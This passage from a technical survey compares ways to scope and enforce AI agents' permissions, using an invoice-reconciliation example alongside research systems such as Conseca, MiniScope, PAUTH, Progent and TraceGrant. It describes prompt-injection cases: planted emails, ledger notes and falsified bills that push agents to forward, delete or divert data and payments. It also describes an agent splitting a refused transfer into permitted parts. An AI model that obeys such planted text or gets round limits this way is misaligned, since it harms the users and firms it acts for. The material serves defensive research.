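McGuinness also suggests limiting a grant to one customer's ledger, but none of the five constraints does that. An accounting firm that wanted this limit would have to define its own constraint and make sure the accounting system supported it. A service that finds a constraint it cannot enforce must refuse the request, because ignoring the constraint would widen the grant. Refusing protects the other customers' ledgers but stops the job. McGuinness therefore advises authorisation servers to use only constraints they know the service supports.

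Exact limits can also exclude items that people expect them to cover. The closing time in the invoice record is 23:59:59 on 30 September in UTC, the international reference time. If a New York supplier issues an invoice at 9 p.m. that day, it is already 1 a.m. on 1 October in UTC. If the accounting system stores the time of issue, the agent cannot read that invoice.

McGuinness's constraints apply to one entry at a time, so they cannot express some useful limits that relate two entries. He gives the example of an agent that may read secrets and write documents but must not write the secrets into the documents. In the invoice job, the constraints cannot require each adjustment to correct an invoice the agent has read.

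A company can add an entry in a richer policy language, such as Cedar, if the service can evaluate it. The authorisation server may be unable to tell whether one Cedar policy is narrower than another. If so, it must issue the entry exactly as approved, and the agent cannot pass the entry to a helper.

### Hardt's mission in prose

In AAuth, Hardt's protocol, the written goal does have force, because later requests have to fit it.

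Hardt set this out in April 2026 in the exploratory *AAuth Mission*. He took the idea from a military doctrine in which commanders state an objective and its constraints and let a unit decide how to achieve it. In his example, an agent proposes to compare its company's prices with those of three competitors. The approving server adds the competitors' names and the location of the current price list. It then hashes the approved text, and the hash becomes the mission's permanent identifier. Hardt knew of no implementations at the time.

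Two missions with the same wording would have had the same identifier, so Hardt recommended adding something unique to the text, such as a timestamp. By version 05 of the main protocol, dated 15 June 2026, Hardt had made the mission a JSON object that must include the time of approval, the approver, the agent and a description. It may also list tools that the agent can use without asking each time. It does not require an end date, and it has no separate field for the user and no policy version.

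A "person server" chosen by the user holds the mission and handles approvals. In the June example, the user wants a trip to Japan for two adults on a budget of about $5,000, and wants to see an itinerary before anything is booked. The agent asks for tools to search the web, book flights and book hotels. The approved list leaves out both booking tools, so the agent must ask the person server before each use of either one. The server assesses the request using the mission description and a log of the agent's earlier requests. A person, an AI model or a set of rules may make the decision.

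McGuinness had criticised AAuth for not defining where lasting authority for a task would be kept. He withdrew that criticism in a blog post, *AAuth now has a mission layer*, after Hardt brought missions into the main protocol. Hardt credits McGuinness's writing with informing his mission lifecycle. The two designs developed partly in response to each other, so their shared features are weak evidence that others would arrive at the same design independently. The IETF posted another *AAuth-Protocol* draft (2026) in August, so details of the June version may be out of date.

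### Precision, flexibility and audit

For the invoice job, McGuinness's record is more precise. Two competent programmers who apply the subset rule to a $600 request should get the same answer. In AAuth, two person servers could reach different decisions on the same mission, and Hardt deliberately leaves the method of decision open. The agent also supplies the justification that the person server evaluates, so if a planted instruction has misled the agent, the justification may be misleading too.

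In AAuth, scopes and conventional policy software handle predictable questions, such as whether an agent has permission to read a particular kind of data. The prose mission adds a further restriction. Hardt intends it for questions that such software cannot answer, such as whether a $10,000 flight is reasonable for a weekend trip.

He argues against putting everything in structured fields because organisations rarely agree on what the fields mean. He cites User-Managed Access, an earlier standard for sharing data between organisations, which he says stalled because the parties could not agree on what permissions meant. This is a serious objection to a universal vocabulary, but a weaker one to McGuinness's draft, which standardises only a few constraints and lets each service name its own actions. A company can agree on those names for its own accounting system, but an agent that meets an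 unfamiliar booking site halfway through a task may have no agreed names to use.

Prose is also more flexible when a task needs services that nobody listed. Hardt rejects a subset rule for chains of services because a flight-booking service may need a payment processor to charge a card, and permission to charge a card is not a narrower form of permission to book a flight. The person server can judge whether the charge fits the trip. Under McGuinness's rule, the agent could pass on payment authority only if the approver had included it from the start. Otherwise it would need a new approval, which is less convenient but seems justified when the agent would gain a new power to spend money.

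AAuth's person server checks requests for tokens against the mission, but one token may cover many actions. Hardt gives an hour as an example of a token's lifetime. In that time, an invoice agent could post dozens of ledger entries without another check. The mission's $500 limit would not stop a $700 entry unless the token or the accounting system also included that limit.

The two designs leave different evidence for an auditor. With McGuinness's record, the auditor can check mechanically whether a token fits within the full authority set, but this check does not explain why the agent requested the token. AAuth's log keeps the agent's reasons, the user's questions and the decisions, which would help in a dispute over a hotel booking. But an auditor cannot recompute those judgements as she can a comparison of two amounts. The log also includes the agent's own reports of what it did, and those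 need checking against the records of the services it used.

AAuth reveals less about the task to outsiders than McGuinness's design does. Services receive the mission's hash and the approver's address, while the mission's text stays with the agent and the person server. In McGuinness's design, the token contains the limits, so any service that receives the token can read the company's $500 ceiling. He recommends a separate token for each service, containing only the entries that the service needs.

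A company could combine the two by enforcing McGuinness's structured limits and letting a judge refuse requests that fall within them. For the invoice job, the judge would have to review each posting before the accounting system accepted it. It could then refuse a $480 adjustment that matched no invoice, but could not approve one for $700.

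## How does a request in plain language become an enforceable scope?

A user who asks for a reconciliation specifies the result and lets the agent decide how to reach it. Someone has to turn that request into limits that software can check, usually before anyone knows what steps the agent will take. On its third day, the invoice agent might find that a supplier has issued a credit note, which the company keeps in a separate system. The job stalls if the scope leaves that system out, but a scope that covers every system the agent might need gives it a lot of access it will never use.

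Developers often choose a wider scope than their software needs. *OAuthHub* (2026), a study of apps that connect to Google accounts, found that Canvas, a website for running courses, requests full access to a student's Google Drive, although all it does is read from the Drive when the student picks a file to submit. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in six connectors, the ready-made links between outside services and the assistants ChatGPT and Claude. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions covering 50 methods (operations that Gmail offers to other software), although 32 would have been enough for its tools. The permissions allowed it to change and delete mail, but the product advertised only reading. These figures date from 2025, and the companies may have changed their connectors since.

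Researchers have proposed several improvements, each starting from a list of permissions, the task and its context, a plan, the exact wording of the task, or a rehearsal.

### Narrowing a list that the client proposes

In ordinary OAuth, the client lists the scopes it wants, and the authorisation server may issue fewer. Applied to an agent, the method has four steps:

1. The harness submits the task with a list of the permissions it expects to use.
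2. The server removes anything that the user has no power to delegate or that company policy forbids.
3. The approver accepts or refuses what is left.
4. The server stores the accepted list as the scope, and later requests have to fit inside it.

McGuinness's server similarly treats the agent's submission as an untrusted proposal. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies this idea to coding agents in a system called CapScope. The harness validates a prediction of what the task will need and turns it into a ceiling on the agent's authority before any repository text or tool output is available. Instructions planted in the repository therefore arrive too late to raise the ceiling. When the agent later hands work to a helper, it proposes the helper's authority in the same call, and that authority must fall within the ceiling.

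The filter removes forbidden permissions but not unnecessary ones. A server can check whether a clerk may read the payroll, but it can't determine from a list of permissions whether reconciling invoices requires the payroll. A client that requests unnecessary permissions will therefore often get them.

### Writing a policy from trusted context

Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, have a language model write a new policy for each task. Their system, Conseca, works like this:

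1. The developer decides which information to trust, usually because an attacker cannot easily alter it. In the prototype this included the user's name, the date, email addresses, and the names of files and folders.
2. A policy model, separate from the agent, receives the task, the trusted information, the tools' documentation and some example policies. It does not read emails or the contents of files.
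3. For each kind of tool call, the policy model writes whether the task may use it, what pattern its arguments must match, and a reason in English.
4. Ordinary code compares every command the agent proposes with the policy. It runs a command that matches and returns any other to the agent with the reason, so that the agent can try something else.

The agent still reads everything, so a planted instruction can mislead it. But the instruction reaches the model that sets the limits only if an attacker can hide it in something the developer trusts, such as a file name.

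In one published example, Alice asks the agent to answer her urgent work emails. The policy bars deletion and allows sending only from Alice, to addresses at work.com, with "urgent" in the subject line. This is too wide because the address pattern does not mark where the address ends, so the agent could also send to bob@work.com.example.net. It is also too narrow, because it would block a reply headed "Re: server down" even if the matter were urgent.

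A policy model that does not read untrusted text cannot predict steps that depend on an email's contents, as when a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in a manager's message.

Tsai and Bagdasarian demonstrated Conseca by adding an email that told the reader to forward messages about security faults to an employee. With no policy, the agent forwarded those messages even when the user had only asked it to sort mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to do whatever the urgent emails requested.

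### Covering a plan with the smallest permissions

Zhu and colleagues' system, MiniScope, starts from a plan and uses no model to choose the permissions.

1. From each service's public documentation, MiniScope works out which methods every OAuth scope allows. A scope ranks below another if its methods are a subset of the other's.
2. The agent submits a plan listing the calls it intends to make.
3. A solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers every call.
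4. MiniScope asks the user about any scope that the agent doesn't already have. The user can allow it once, for the session or always, or refuse.
5. MiniScope checks each call against the granted scopes. It keeps the real credentials itself, so the agent cannot go round the check.

In the third step, let x(s) be 1 if the solver selects scope s and 0 if it does not, and let c(s) be the scope's cost, which Zhu and colleagues base on the number of methods it allows. The solver then minimises

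```
Σ c(s) · x(s)    over all scopes s
```

on condition that, for every call e in the plan, it selects at least one scope that allows e. Choosing scopes one call at a time would be simpler, but 24 of Google Calendar's 37 methods accept more than one scope, and the best choice for one call depends on what the others need.

The cost formula can lead the solver to choose a broader scope than necessary. Suppose scope A allows four methods and scope B allows five, three of which are also in A, while scope R allows seven, including all of those in A and B. A and B together allow only six methods, but a formula that adds up the methods in each scope counts the shared three twice. The total is then nine for A and B and seven for R, so the solver picks R. Zhu and colleagues let developers substitute another cost formula.

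*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) found that a task may have no single smallest grant. Xu treats one grant as smaller than another only if it allows a subset of the other's operations. Among tasks that Xu generated from the permission tables for Microsoft Graph, which opens Microsoft's office services to other software, 29.8–33.3% had two or more minimal grants, none of which contained another. The share was 3.2% for tasks built similarly from Google's tables. Nobody knows the rate for real agents' work.

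One of Xu's examples is reading a project's details in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. One permission that allows this covers 286 methods, some of which change data. Another is read-only but covers 565 methods across 27 services. A solver that picks the permission with the fewest methods would choose the first, which lets the agent change data. A company that fears altered data more than exposed data would want the second. Xu also gave six frontier models lists of minimal and larger grants. They picked a minimal one in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, but in 22.1% they picked a grant that another option equalled or beat on all four of Xu's measures of risk. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to the approver.

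MiniScope also inherits any fault in the plan. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, an email contains an instruction to delete the message after replying, and the agent adds the deletion to its plan. The solver correctly determines that the new plan needs full access to Gmail, and MiniScope asks the user for permission. The attack fails if the user refuses, but if the user had previously chosen "always allow" for full access, MiniScope would have run the deletion without asking.

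### Deriving every argument from the task

A permission to transfer money allows any amount to any recipient. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes PAUTH, in which the service that receives a call works out what each argument should be. Its main example is a user who wants to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase bank account, if the balance is over $1,000.

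1. The user signs the text of the task, and the agent sends it to both companies' servers.
2. On Chase's server, a language model with no access to outside data translates the text into a short program in a restricted form of Python. If the program breaks the restrictions, the model gets two more tries, after which the server authorises nothing.
3. Ordinary code extracts the parts of the program that determine the payment. Sharma and colleagues call the result a natural-language slice. It consists of the expected call, a formula for each argument and any conditions. The server never runs the program itself.
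4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in an envelope, a signed object that states both the value and the call that produced it.
5. The agent asks Chase to pay $300 and attaches the envelope. Chase verifies Citi's signature, confirms that the balance is over $1,000, divides it by four and compares the result with the requested amount.

In simplified form, Chase's slice is:

```
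let balance = Citi.getBalance(user)
assert balance > 1000
Chase.transfer(user, Citi, balance / 4)
```

A request for $301, or for $300 to somebody else, does not match, so Chase asks the user. The agent cannot invent a balance because it cannot forge Citi's signature. These checks let Chase's server see the whole text of the task and, in this case, the Citi balance.

Sharma and colleagues' method is more exact than any fixed limit. They point out that a $500 ceiling would let an agent pay $499 when the user had asked it to pay $100. However, their method needs a task that determines every argument. If a value comes from a file or from a model's judgement, the slice contains a placeholder that no value can match, and the server prompts the user. The agent can avoid this interruption by looking up the value first and writing it into the task for the user to sign.

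PAUTH would suit the invoice job poorly because the restricted programs have no loops, nobody knows at the start how many invoices there will be, and matching ledger entries to invoices often takes judgement. It could authorise one named correction, but it would probably interrupt the clerk for most of the others.

### Rehearsing the task

In *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, Nelson (2026) proposes that the agent simulate the task before the user grants any permissions. The simulation runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to real resources. Software records every resource the agent tries to reach and drafts a scope from that record. The user reads a plain-language summary and signs only the parts they approve. The signed receipt also records whether the simulation ran out of time and whether it raised any risk flags. If the agent later needs something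 outside the scope, the user can sign an extra receipt for that one action.

A rehearsal could reveal that the invoice agent means to export the whole ledger before it exports anything. But it records what the agent tries to do, which may be more than the task requires. It can also miss steps that depend on real data. With no real invoices in the sandbox, for example, the agent would never come across the credit note. Another model might also behave differently, so Nelson allows the receipt to include a fingerprint of the model. The check then fails if the operator substitutes a different one. Nelson's draft of June 2026 is an independent submission with an open-source implementation, but having working code does not establish how often a rehearsed scope fits the real job.

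Zhou and Zhang suggest exploring the real systems in stages instead. The user first authorises limited exploration, the agent uses what it learns to choose a plan, and any wider access needs separate approval, as in Progent, a system that checks tool calls. Xu notes that the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, similarly recommends starting with few permissions and requesting more when needed. The invoice agent could find the credit note this way, but this would expose real company data before anyone has approved a plan.

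### How far the test results carry

The published tests of Conseca, MiniScope and PAUTH measured different things.

| | Conseca | MiniScope | PAUTH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 20 written by the researchers | Requests that a model wrote for ten real applications | 100, of which 95 come from an existing benchmark |
| Models | Gemini 1.5 Pro | None in the solver; five in the comparison | GPT-4.1, and three others on some of the tasks |
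| Baselines | No policy; two fixed policies | No checks; separate permission for each method; a model that chooses scopes | No figures for another system |
| Legitimate work refused | Agent completed 12.0 tasks on average, against 14.0 with no policy | Not among its three measures | None of 100 reworded tasks; 29 of 100 in their original wording |
| Violations missed | None reported with one planted email | Not among its three measures | None of 634 |

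Conseca's result compares well with those of the fixed policies. Under a policy that allowed everything except deletion, the agent completed 12.2 tasks but the forwarding was not stopped, and under one that blocked every change it completed none. Conseca did refuse some harmless steps that the task did not strictly need, such as creating an empty file before writing a summary into it.

Zhu and colleagues compared the permissions chosen by MiniScope's solver with those chosen by language models. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the solver's permissions for 70–83% of requests, and two open models did so for 20–34%. On average, GPT-5's choices allowed 3–12% more methods than the solver's. The comparison is evidence that models add surplus permissions, but it can't establish that the solver is right, because the solver's answer was the standard. MiniScope added 1–6% to running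 time. In a simulated three months of Gmail use, it asked for confirmation on 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was.

Sharma and colleagues built AuthBench, the benchmark for PAUTH, by adding five shopping tasks to AgentDojo, a set of mock banking, messaging, travel and office tasks for studying prompt injection. They also rewrote tasks that left out details. For example, they added the new amount and the payment's label to "Please check and update my rent payment". With the original wording, 29 tasks led a server to ask the user. The researchers count this as correct because those tasks did not determine every argument, but a user would still be interrupted 29 times.

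The PAUTH evaluation produced its 634 adversarial calls by replaying each task correctly and then issuing calls that changed an amount or recipient, used a tool the task did not involve, or skipped a condition. A check that requires an exact match will refuse all of these as long as the slice is right. The result is therefore mainly evidence that GPT-4.1 can translate 100 clearly worded tasks, which is useful but does not show that PAUTH blocks every attack. Nobody attacked the translation, and the system's designers also wrote the refinements and the violations. The 634 calls were not a random sample of possible violations, since 104 came from the five shopping tasks, and even zero misses in a random sample of that size would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 0.5%. Surapani and colleagues note that the field has no agreed way to evaluate such systems, and would measure false refusals,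 the burden on users and delay as well as blocked attacks.

### When a model writes the policy

Models write Conseca's policies and PAUTH's programs directly. In MiniScope and in Nelson's rehearsal, a model chooses the actions, and software computes the scope from them. One model's mistake may therefore end up in the limit placed on another.

Deterministic checking always gives the same answer for the same call under the same policy. A line in an invoice therefore can't sway the check, and a tester can reproduce any decision. But the check enforces a faulty policy just as reliably, so Conseca's code would accept bob@work.com.example.net every time. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Conseca for assuming that the policy model is safe. It adds that a misled agent could work out what the policy is likely to allow and combine permitted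 steps to do something harmful.

Sharma and colleagues argue that translation errors are mostly harmless, because a faulty program permits a wrong call only if its values happen to match those in the call, which is very unlikely with so many possible account numbers and amounts. This argument works for random errors, but misreadings are not random, and the agent's model may misread a task in the same way as the server's, especially if they are the same model.

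One of the slices they print shows how this could happen. The user wants to refund 10.00 that a friend has just sent. The slice picks the first incoming payment of exactly 10.00 among the ten most recent transactions, without identifying the friend. Two of the researchers inspected the slices for all 100 tasks and judged them faithful. This one caused no trouble in the mock account, but if a stranger had also sent 10.00, the agent might request a refund to the stranger and the bank would accept it.

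Recording the policy version also deals with the risk that a model will write a different policy each time. Once the server has stored the approved policy, every check can use the same text, and an investigator can see which limits were in force. McGuinness's `policy_version` field identifies only the company's rules, so a server that used a model to write scopes would also have to log the model, its prompt and its inputs to explain how a scope came about.

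A stored policy also gives the rest of the system something to match. Zhou and Zhang express the requirement as

```
α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧
```

where P is the approved policy, M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it, E gives the effects that those controls allow, α translates the effects into the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is everything that P permits. The condition concerns whether the system preserves the policy, not whether the policy captured what the user wanted. It can also fail after approval if a tool changes. A summarising tool might start sending documents to an outside company while keeping its name and arguments. Nelson's receipts can include a hash of the tools' descriptions, but that reveals only a change in the description.

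Human review can catch a policy that misstates the user's wishes if the reviewer sees the limits that will be enforced. Conseca lets developers ask the user to approve a policy and its reasons. Alice could agree with the stated reason, that replies go only to colleagues, and still approve a pattern that lets outsiders through. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts, possibly automated ones, to confirm that the reasons match the rules. PAUTH's users sign the task, not the slice, and the design assumes that they read every task carefully, which they may not do. Careless reading is more dangerous when the agent rewrites the task for signature, because a manipulated prompt may request a broader slice than the user intended, as Surapani and colleagues warn.

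A company can contain many of these errors by having a person set a ceiling first and accepting a generated policy only if it passes the subset rule. If the policy model writes $5,000 where the ceiling is $500, the server rejects the policy. This works best for amounts, dates and named resources, because text patterns like Conseca's are much harder to compare. A policy within the ceiling can still be too wide. For example, if the ceiling has no date limit, a policy that needs one will pass without it.

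## How does the surrounding system enforce the record?

A stored scope has no effect until software compares the agent's actions with it. For the invoice agent, the software checks every ledger entry, including any that helper agents post, before the accounting system accepts it.

### One ledger entry, from proposal to effect

Suppose the model proposes an adjustment of $212.40 against one of the invoices. Designs differ in detail, but a full check would go roughly like this:

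1. The harness finds the tool call in the model's output and passes it to the enforcement point. The accounting system has not yet received anything.
2. The enforcement point writes out the complete request, with the operation, company, ledger, invoice, amount and currency, and keeps a fixed copy.
3. It looks up the authorisation record, confirms that the grant is still active and reads any running totals.
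4. It compares each part of the request with the scope.
5. It allows the call, refuses it or sends it to the approver. It refuses any call that no rule covers.
6. If the call may go ahead, the harness attaches the credential and sends the fixed copy to the accounting system.
7. The enforcement point logs the request, the decision and the accounting system's reply, and updates the totals.

Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* requires a fixed copy because DPoP, the OAuth extension usually used to protect tokens, does not cover a request's contents. DPoP makes the harness prove with each request that it holds a secret key, so a thief cannot use a stolen token without the key. But the proof covers only the request's type and address, so it would still be valid if a fault changed $212.40 to $21,240 after the check.

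Silverlock also wants the log to come from the enforcement points rather than the model's account. Each log entry should identify the task and the person behind it, and show whether the agent read or changed data. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments.

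### Where the check can sit

Surapani and colleagues compare six places to put an enforcement point. The table below combines the three that sit in or beside the harness and adds the network, which Silverlock covers.

| Place | Information available for the check | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The task, the tool, its arguments and the earlier steps | Anything the agent does outside the harness's tools |
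| Tool gateway, a server between the agent and its tools | The operation, the object and any limits in the token | Tools that don't use the gateway; permitted operations that the task did not call for |
| Network | The destination of each connection, including those that child programs open | A wrong amount or recipient inside encrypted traffic to a permitted site |
| Operating system | Files, programs and connections on the agent's machine | An unauthorised email or payment sent through a permitted program |
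| Service that owns the resource | The actual object and operation, whichever route the request took | A request that the credential allows but the task does not |

Checks close to the model can use the most information about the task, but an agent can get round them more easily. A check at the service is hard to avoid, but the request may show only whose credential was used. The accounting system would be the best place to enforce the invoice agent's $500 limit, provided that each request included the limit. Many services cannot read such limits, so a company will usually need checks in more than one place.

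AWS, Amazon's cloud business, leaves most of the enforcement to the services the agent calls. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* describes a demonstration built on AgentCore, an AWS product for running agents. Sales and finance staff use the same agent to look up customers. Each employee logs in and gets a token that includes their department. AgentCore checks the token before the agent runs. The database then returns only that department's records, and Salesforce, an outside service, applies its own sharing rules. A planted instruction can make the agent request finance records on behalf of a salesperson, but the database won't return them.

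The demonstration is weaker where AWS's document store filters results by department label. According to AWS, this filter works only at the application layer. For stricter separation, AWS recommends separate stores with their own access policies.

AWS's design limits the agent to what its user may do, which can be far more than the task needs. An accounts clerk who may post entries of up to $10,000 would pass that limit on to the agent, even if she meant to allow only $500. Surapani and colleagues find the same gap in the access controls that AWS, Google and Microsoft offer for agents. These controls can restrict an agent to certain tools or services, but the agent's credential does not identify the task that justifies a call.

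Silverlock's model starts from the task. Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network and sells security services on it, published the model as a reference architecture, so it is a vendor's proposal rather than the record of a tested deployment. The model puts one set of checks in the harness and another in the network, so that a fault in one does not disable the other. Both depend on the same stored task state and must refuse requests if they cannot read it.

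Silverlock's main example is also a reconciliation agent. Every night it fetches a report from a payment processor, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary to the finance team's channel. It can also open a support case with the processor. The grant lasts ten minutes. When the report arrives, the harness withholds it from the model and removes the agent's access to the processor and its support desk. It releases the report only after every enforcement point has confirmed the change. Silverlock calls this mechanism the Trust Ratchet, because the agent's authority can shrink during a task but never grow back.

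In the example, somebody has planted an instruction in a ledger for the agent to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries, but the harness blocks the attachment. The network also blocks a direct connection to the support desk. The agent can still post its summary, but only as a status and some totals, with no free text that could contain customer data.

The ratchet also blocks legitimate work. The agent would normally have to compare the report with the ledgers to find a discrepancy worth raising with the processor, and by then it has lost access to the support desk. Somebody would have to authorise a new task to open the case. Silverlock accepts that a broad ratchet policy will refuse harmless actions, and suggests using these refusals to improve the next version of the grant.

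### Progent's rules for tool calls

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, check calls against rules about a tool's name and arguments. In simplified form, two rules for the invoice agent might be:

```
forbid post_entry when account == "payroll"
allow  post_entry when 0 < amount and amount <= 500 and currency == "USD"
```

Progent collects the rules for the tool the agent called and tests the `forbid` rules before the `allow` rules. The first rule whose conditions hold decides the outcome, and if none hold, Progent blocks the call. A $212.40 entry in the supplies account passes, but any entry in the payroll account fails. Without the lower bound, a −$5,000 entry in the supplies account would also pass, because it is less than $500.

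When Progent refuses an action, it can stop the agent, ask the user what to do, or send the agent a message with the reason. Shi and colleagues used the message option in their tests so that the agent could look for another way to finish the task.

In Progent, a language model writes the first policy from the user's request and may propose a new one after a tool result. An attacker may have written part of that result, so Progent checks the proposal with a solver, a program that searches for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not. The new policy takes effect automatically only if no such call exists. Otherwise, the new policy would widen the agent's authority, so it needs approval.

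Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and on Agent Security Bench (ASB), which covers ten fields, such as finance, law and healthcare. GPT-4o ran the agent and also wrote the policies. Attacks succeeded in 39.9% of AgentDojo cases without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. These results assume a careless user who approves every update that widens the agent's authority. Only 6% of updates would have done so. Without any updates, the first policy reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%.

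GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones resist more attacks without help. Progent still reduced the share of attacks that succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 from 6.8% to 0.5%.

Shi and colleagues excluded two AgentDojo attacks that rules of this kind cannot stop. These attacks persuade the agent to choose a different hotel, and the rules can't block them because the agent needs permission to book hotels and the attacker's choice is a real hotel. On ASB, most of the successful attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Rules the researchers wrote by hand stopped these attacks too.

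*NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into checks on tool calls, shows that a benchmark can miscount successful attacks. Its checks let through one attack on AgentDojo's travel tasks with a Gemma model and two with a Llama model, and none on the other tasks. One of these attacks added a calendar event, which passed because the check was weaker than the written policy. But in the banking tasks, planted instructions also diverted payments to the user's existing payees, and the benchmark did not count these as successful attacks. The benchmark also counted attacks as successful in 10.5% of the Llama model's messaging cases, although no malicious call that changed anything had run.

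### Twenty permitted entries

If the invoice grant allows entries of up to $500 each and sets no other limit on amounts, the agent could post twenty entries of $500 and move $10,000, and every entry would pass. Progent's rules would not stop this, because they refer only to the arguments of the current call. The subset rule would not stop it either.

An agent can get around a limit even when it is not under attack. Progent's default refusal message gives the reason for the refusal and asks the agent to try other tools or arguments. An agent that needed to make a $10,000 correction might, if refused, split it into twenty parts.

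The enforcement point can prevent this by keeping a running total. Let T be the total that the grant allows, S the sum of entries already posted and H the sum held for entries still in progress. It accepts a new entry of amount a only if

```
a <= 500   and   S + H + a <= T
```

If T is $2,000, the agent can post four entries of $500, and the enforcement point refuses the fifth.

Enforcement is harder when several agents work at once. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to buy one item. The agent passes the job to two helpers and lets each buy one. Both helpers stay within their own limits, but together they buy two items. Agents can also overspend a shared budget if two of them read the remaining balance before either spends. The enforcement point therefore has to check the balance and reserve the amount in a single step that no other request can interrupt.

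If a connection fails and the accounting system doesn't reply to a $400 entry, it is unclear whether the entry went through. Ordinary software can send the request again with the same identifier, which lets the accounting system recognise the duplicate. But as Zhou and Zhang point out, an agent may change its plan after a timeout. It might post two entries of $200 instead, and the accounting system would treat both as new. Keeping the $400 on hold until somebody establishes what happened protects the $2,000 total, but preventing the duplicate correction would also require the enforcement point to check for earlier entries against the same invoice.

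A total for the whole job would still let the agent correct a $900 error with two entries of $450. To prevent this, the company could add a separate total for each invoice. Other harmful sequences involve no amounts, such as when the grant allows the agent both to read a confidential file and to send an email, and it does one after the other. Silverlock's ratchet is meant for that case.

Surapani and colleagues rated ten families of mechanisms against seven requirements for authorising agents. The only requirement for which no family earned more than a "partial" rating was a task-specific limit on what an agent can put together across several calls.

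### TraceGrant's ledger

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGrant*, check each call against the progress of the whole task. Before the agent reads any outside data, a language model turns the user's request into a contract, which states:

- which operations the agent may perform, and how many times;
- which steps the task requires, and in what order;
- where each sensitive argument, such as an amount or a recipient, must come from;
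- what result shows that a step has succeeded.

Ordinary code then checks the contract and rejects it if, for example, two steps each depend on the other or a sensitive argument has no source. TraceGrant keeps its own task ledger, separate from the company's accounts, to store the evidence so far, the state of each step and the number of calls left.

If a user asked the invoice agent to correct one ledger entry to match its invoice, the process would be:

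1. The contract requires the agent to read the invoice and the existing entry, and then to post one correction equal to the difference.
2. The agent reads both. TraceGrant stores the two amounts as evidence, because they came from the tools, queries and fields that the contract specifies.
3. The agent proposes a correction. TraceGrant confirms that the contract allows the operation, the reading steps are complete, the amount follows from the stored evidence and one call remains.
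4. TraceGrant issues a certificate for that exact call, which works once.
5. When the accounting system replies, TraceGrant compares the call and its result with the certificate. If they match and the correction has succeeded, it issues a receipt and marks the step as complete.
6. TraceGrant accepts the agent's claim to have finished only if every required step is complete.

If the agent proposes an amount without evidence, TraceGrant reports what is missing so that the agent can look for it. McGuinness's record would allow the $480 adjustment that matches no invoice, but a contract like this would stop it.

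A whole quarter's invoices would be harder to handle. When an argument could come from any of several records, TraceGrant selects one with a fixed rule, and refuses the call if the rule matches no record or more than one. Matching invoices to ledger entries often takes more judgement than a fixed rule allows. TraceGrant also limits the number of calls but not the total amount of money, so a contract that allowed twenty entries of $500 would let the agent move $10,000 unless the company added its own limit on the total.

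### Test results and costs

Liao and colleagues tested TraceGrant and several other defences with the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Benchmark | Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | None | 9.6% | 85.3% | 73.1% |
| AgentDojo | Progent | 1.5% | 73.6% | 60.6% |
| AgentDojo | TraceGrant | 0% | 80.7% | 77.3% |
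| ASB | None | 85.0% | 84.0% | 42.0% |
| ASB | Progent | 4.0% | 78.3% | 68.5% |
| ASB | TraceGrant | 0% | 80.5% | 83.0% |

Liao and colleagues ran 949 attack cases from AgentDojo and 400 from ASB, each three times. The zero result on ASB is less impressive than it looks, because TraceGrant made its list of acceptable tools before the benchmark added the malicious tools that its attacks rely on, so no contract could include one.

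The AgentDojo result is also partly due to the model, which resisted most attacks with no defence. When the researchers switched off the checks on individual calls but kept the contract, attacks still succeeded in only 0.76% of cases. To test the checks directly, they submitted 82 improper calls themselves, without using a model to propose them. TraceGrant refused all 82. With the checks switched off, 88.6% went through. This test is better evidence that the checks work than the benchmark score, which depends partly on how often the model proposes improper calls.

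Attackers who knew how TraceGrant worked did better, succeeding in 2 of 100 selected high-risk cases. In one, the user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker had changed the account number and amount in the bill. TraceGrant confirmed that both values came from the right file, and the payment went to the attacker. In the other, the user asked the agent to adjust a rent payment to match a landlord's notice. The attacker had added a new account number to the notice. The contract gave a source for the amount but none for the recipient, which was an optional argument, so TraceGrant let the agent change the recipient.

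Two annotators had written reference contracts for all 97 AgentDojo tasks, and none of TraceGrant's contracts was wider than its reference. The references probably had the same gap. The bill attack is harder to prevent because better contracts would not help. A supplier who sends the company a false invoice could get the agent to make a false adjustment with all the evidence in order.

TraceGrant's protection slows agents down. On AgentDojo, the average task took 30.2 seconds with TraceGrant and 22.9 seconds without it, an increase of 32%. On ASB, the average rose by 41%, from 25.0 to 35.1 seconds. TraceGrant made about one extra model call per task, and the models processed 37% more tokens on AgentDojo and 25% more on ASB.

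When there was no attack, TraceGrant also lowered the share of tasks the agent completed, by 4.6 percentage points on AgentDojo and 3.5 points on ASB. Some of this drop may come from the test setup, because TraceGrant asks the user to approve certain suspicious calls, and the benchmarks have no user. Under attack, the agent completed more tasks with TraceGrant than without it. On these figures, TraceGrant would increase the number of completed tasks overall if attacks affected more than about 52% of tasks like AgentDojo's, or 8% of tasks like ASB's. Most companies face fewer attacks than that, so their agents would complete somewhat fewer tasks with TraceGrant.

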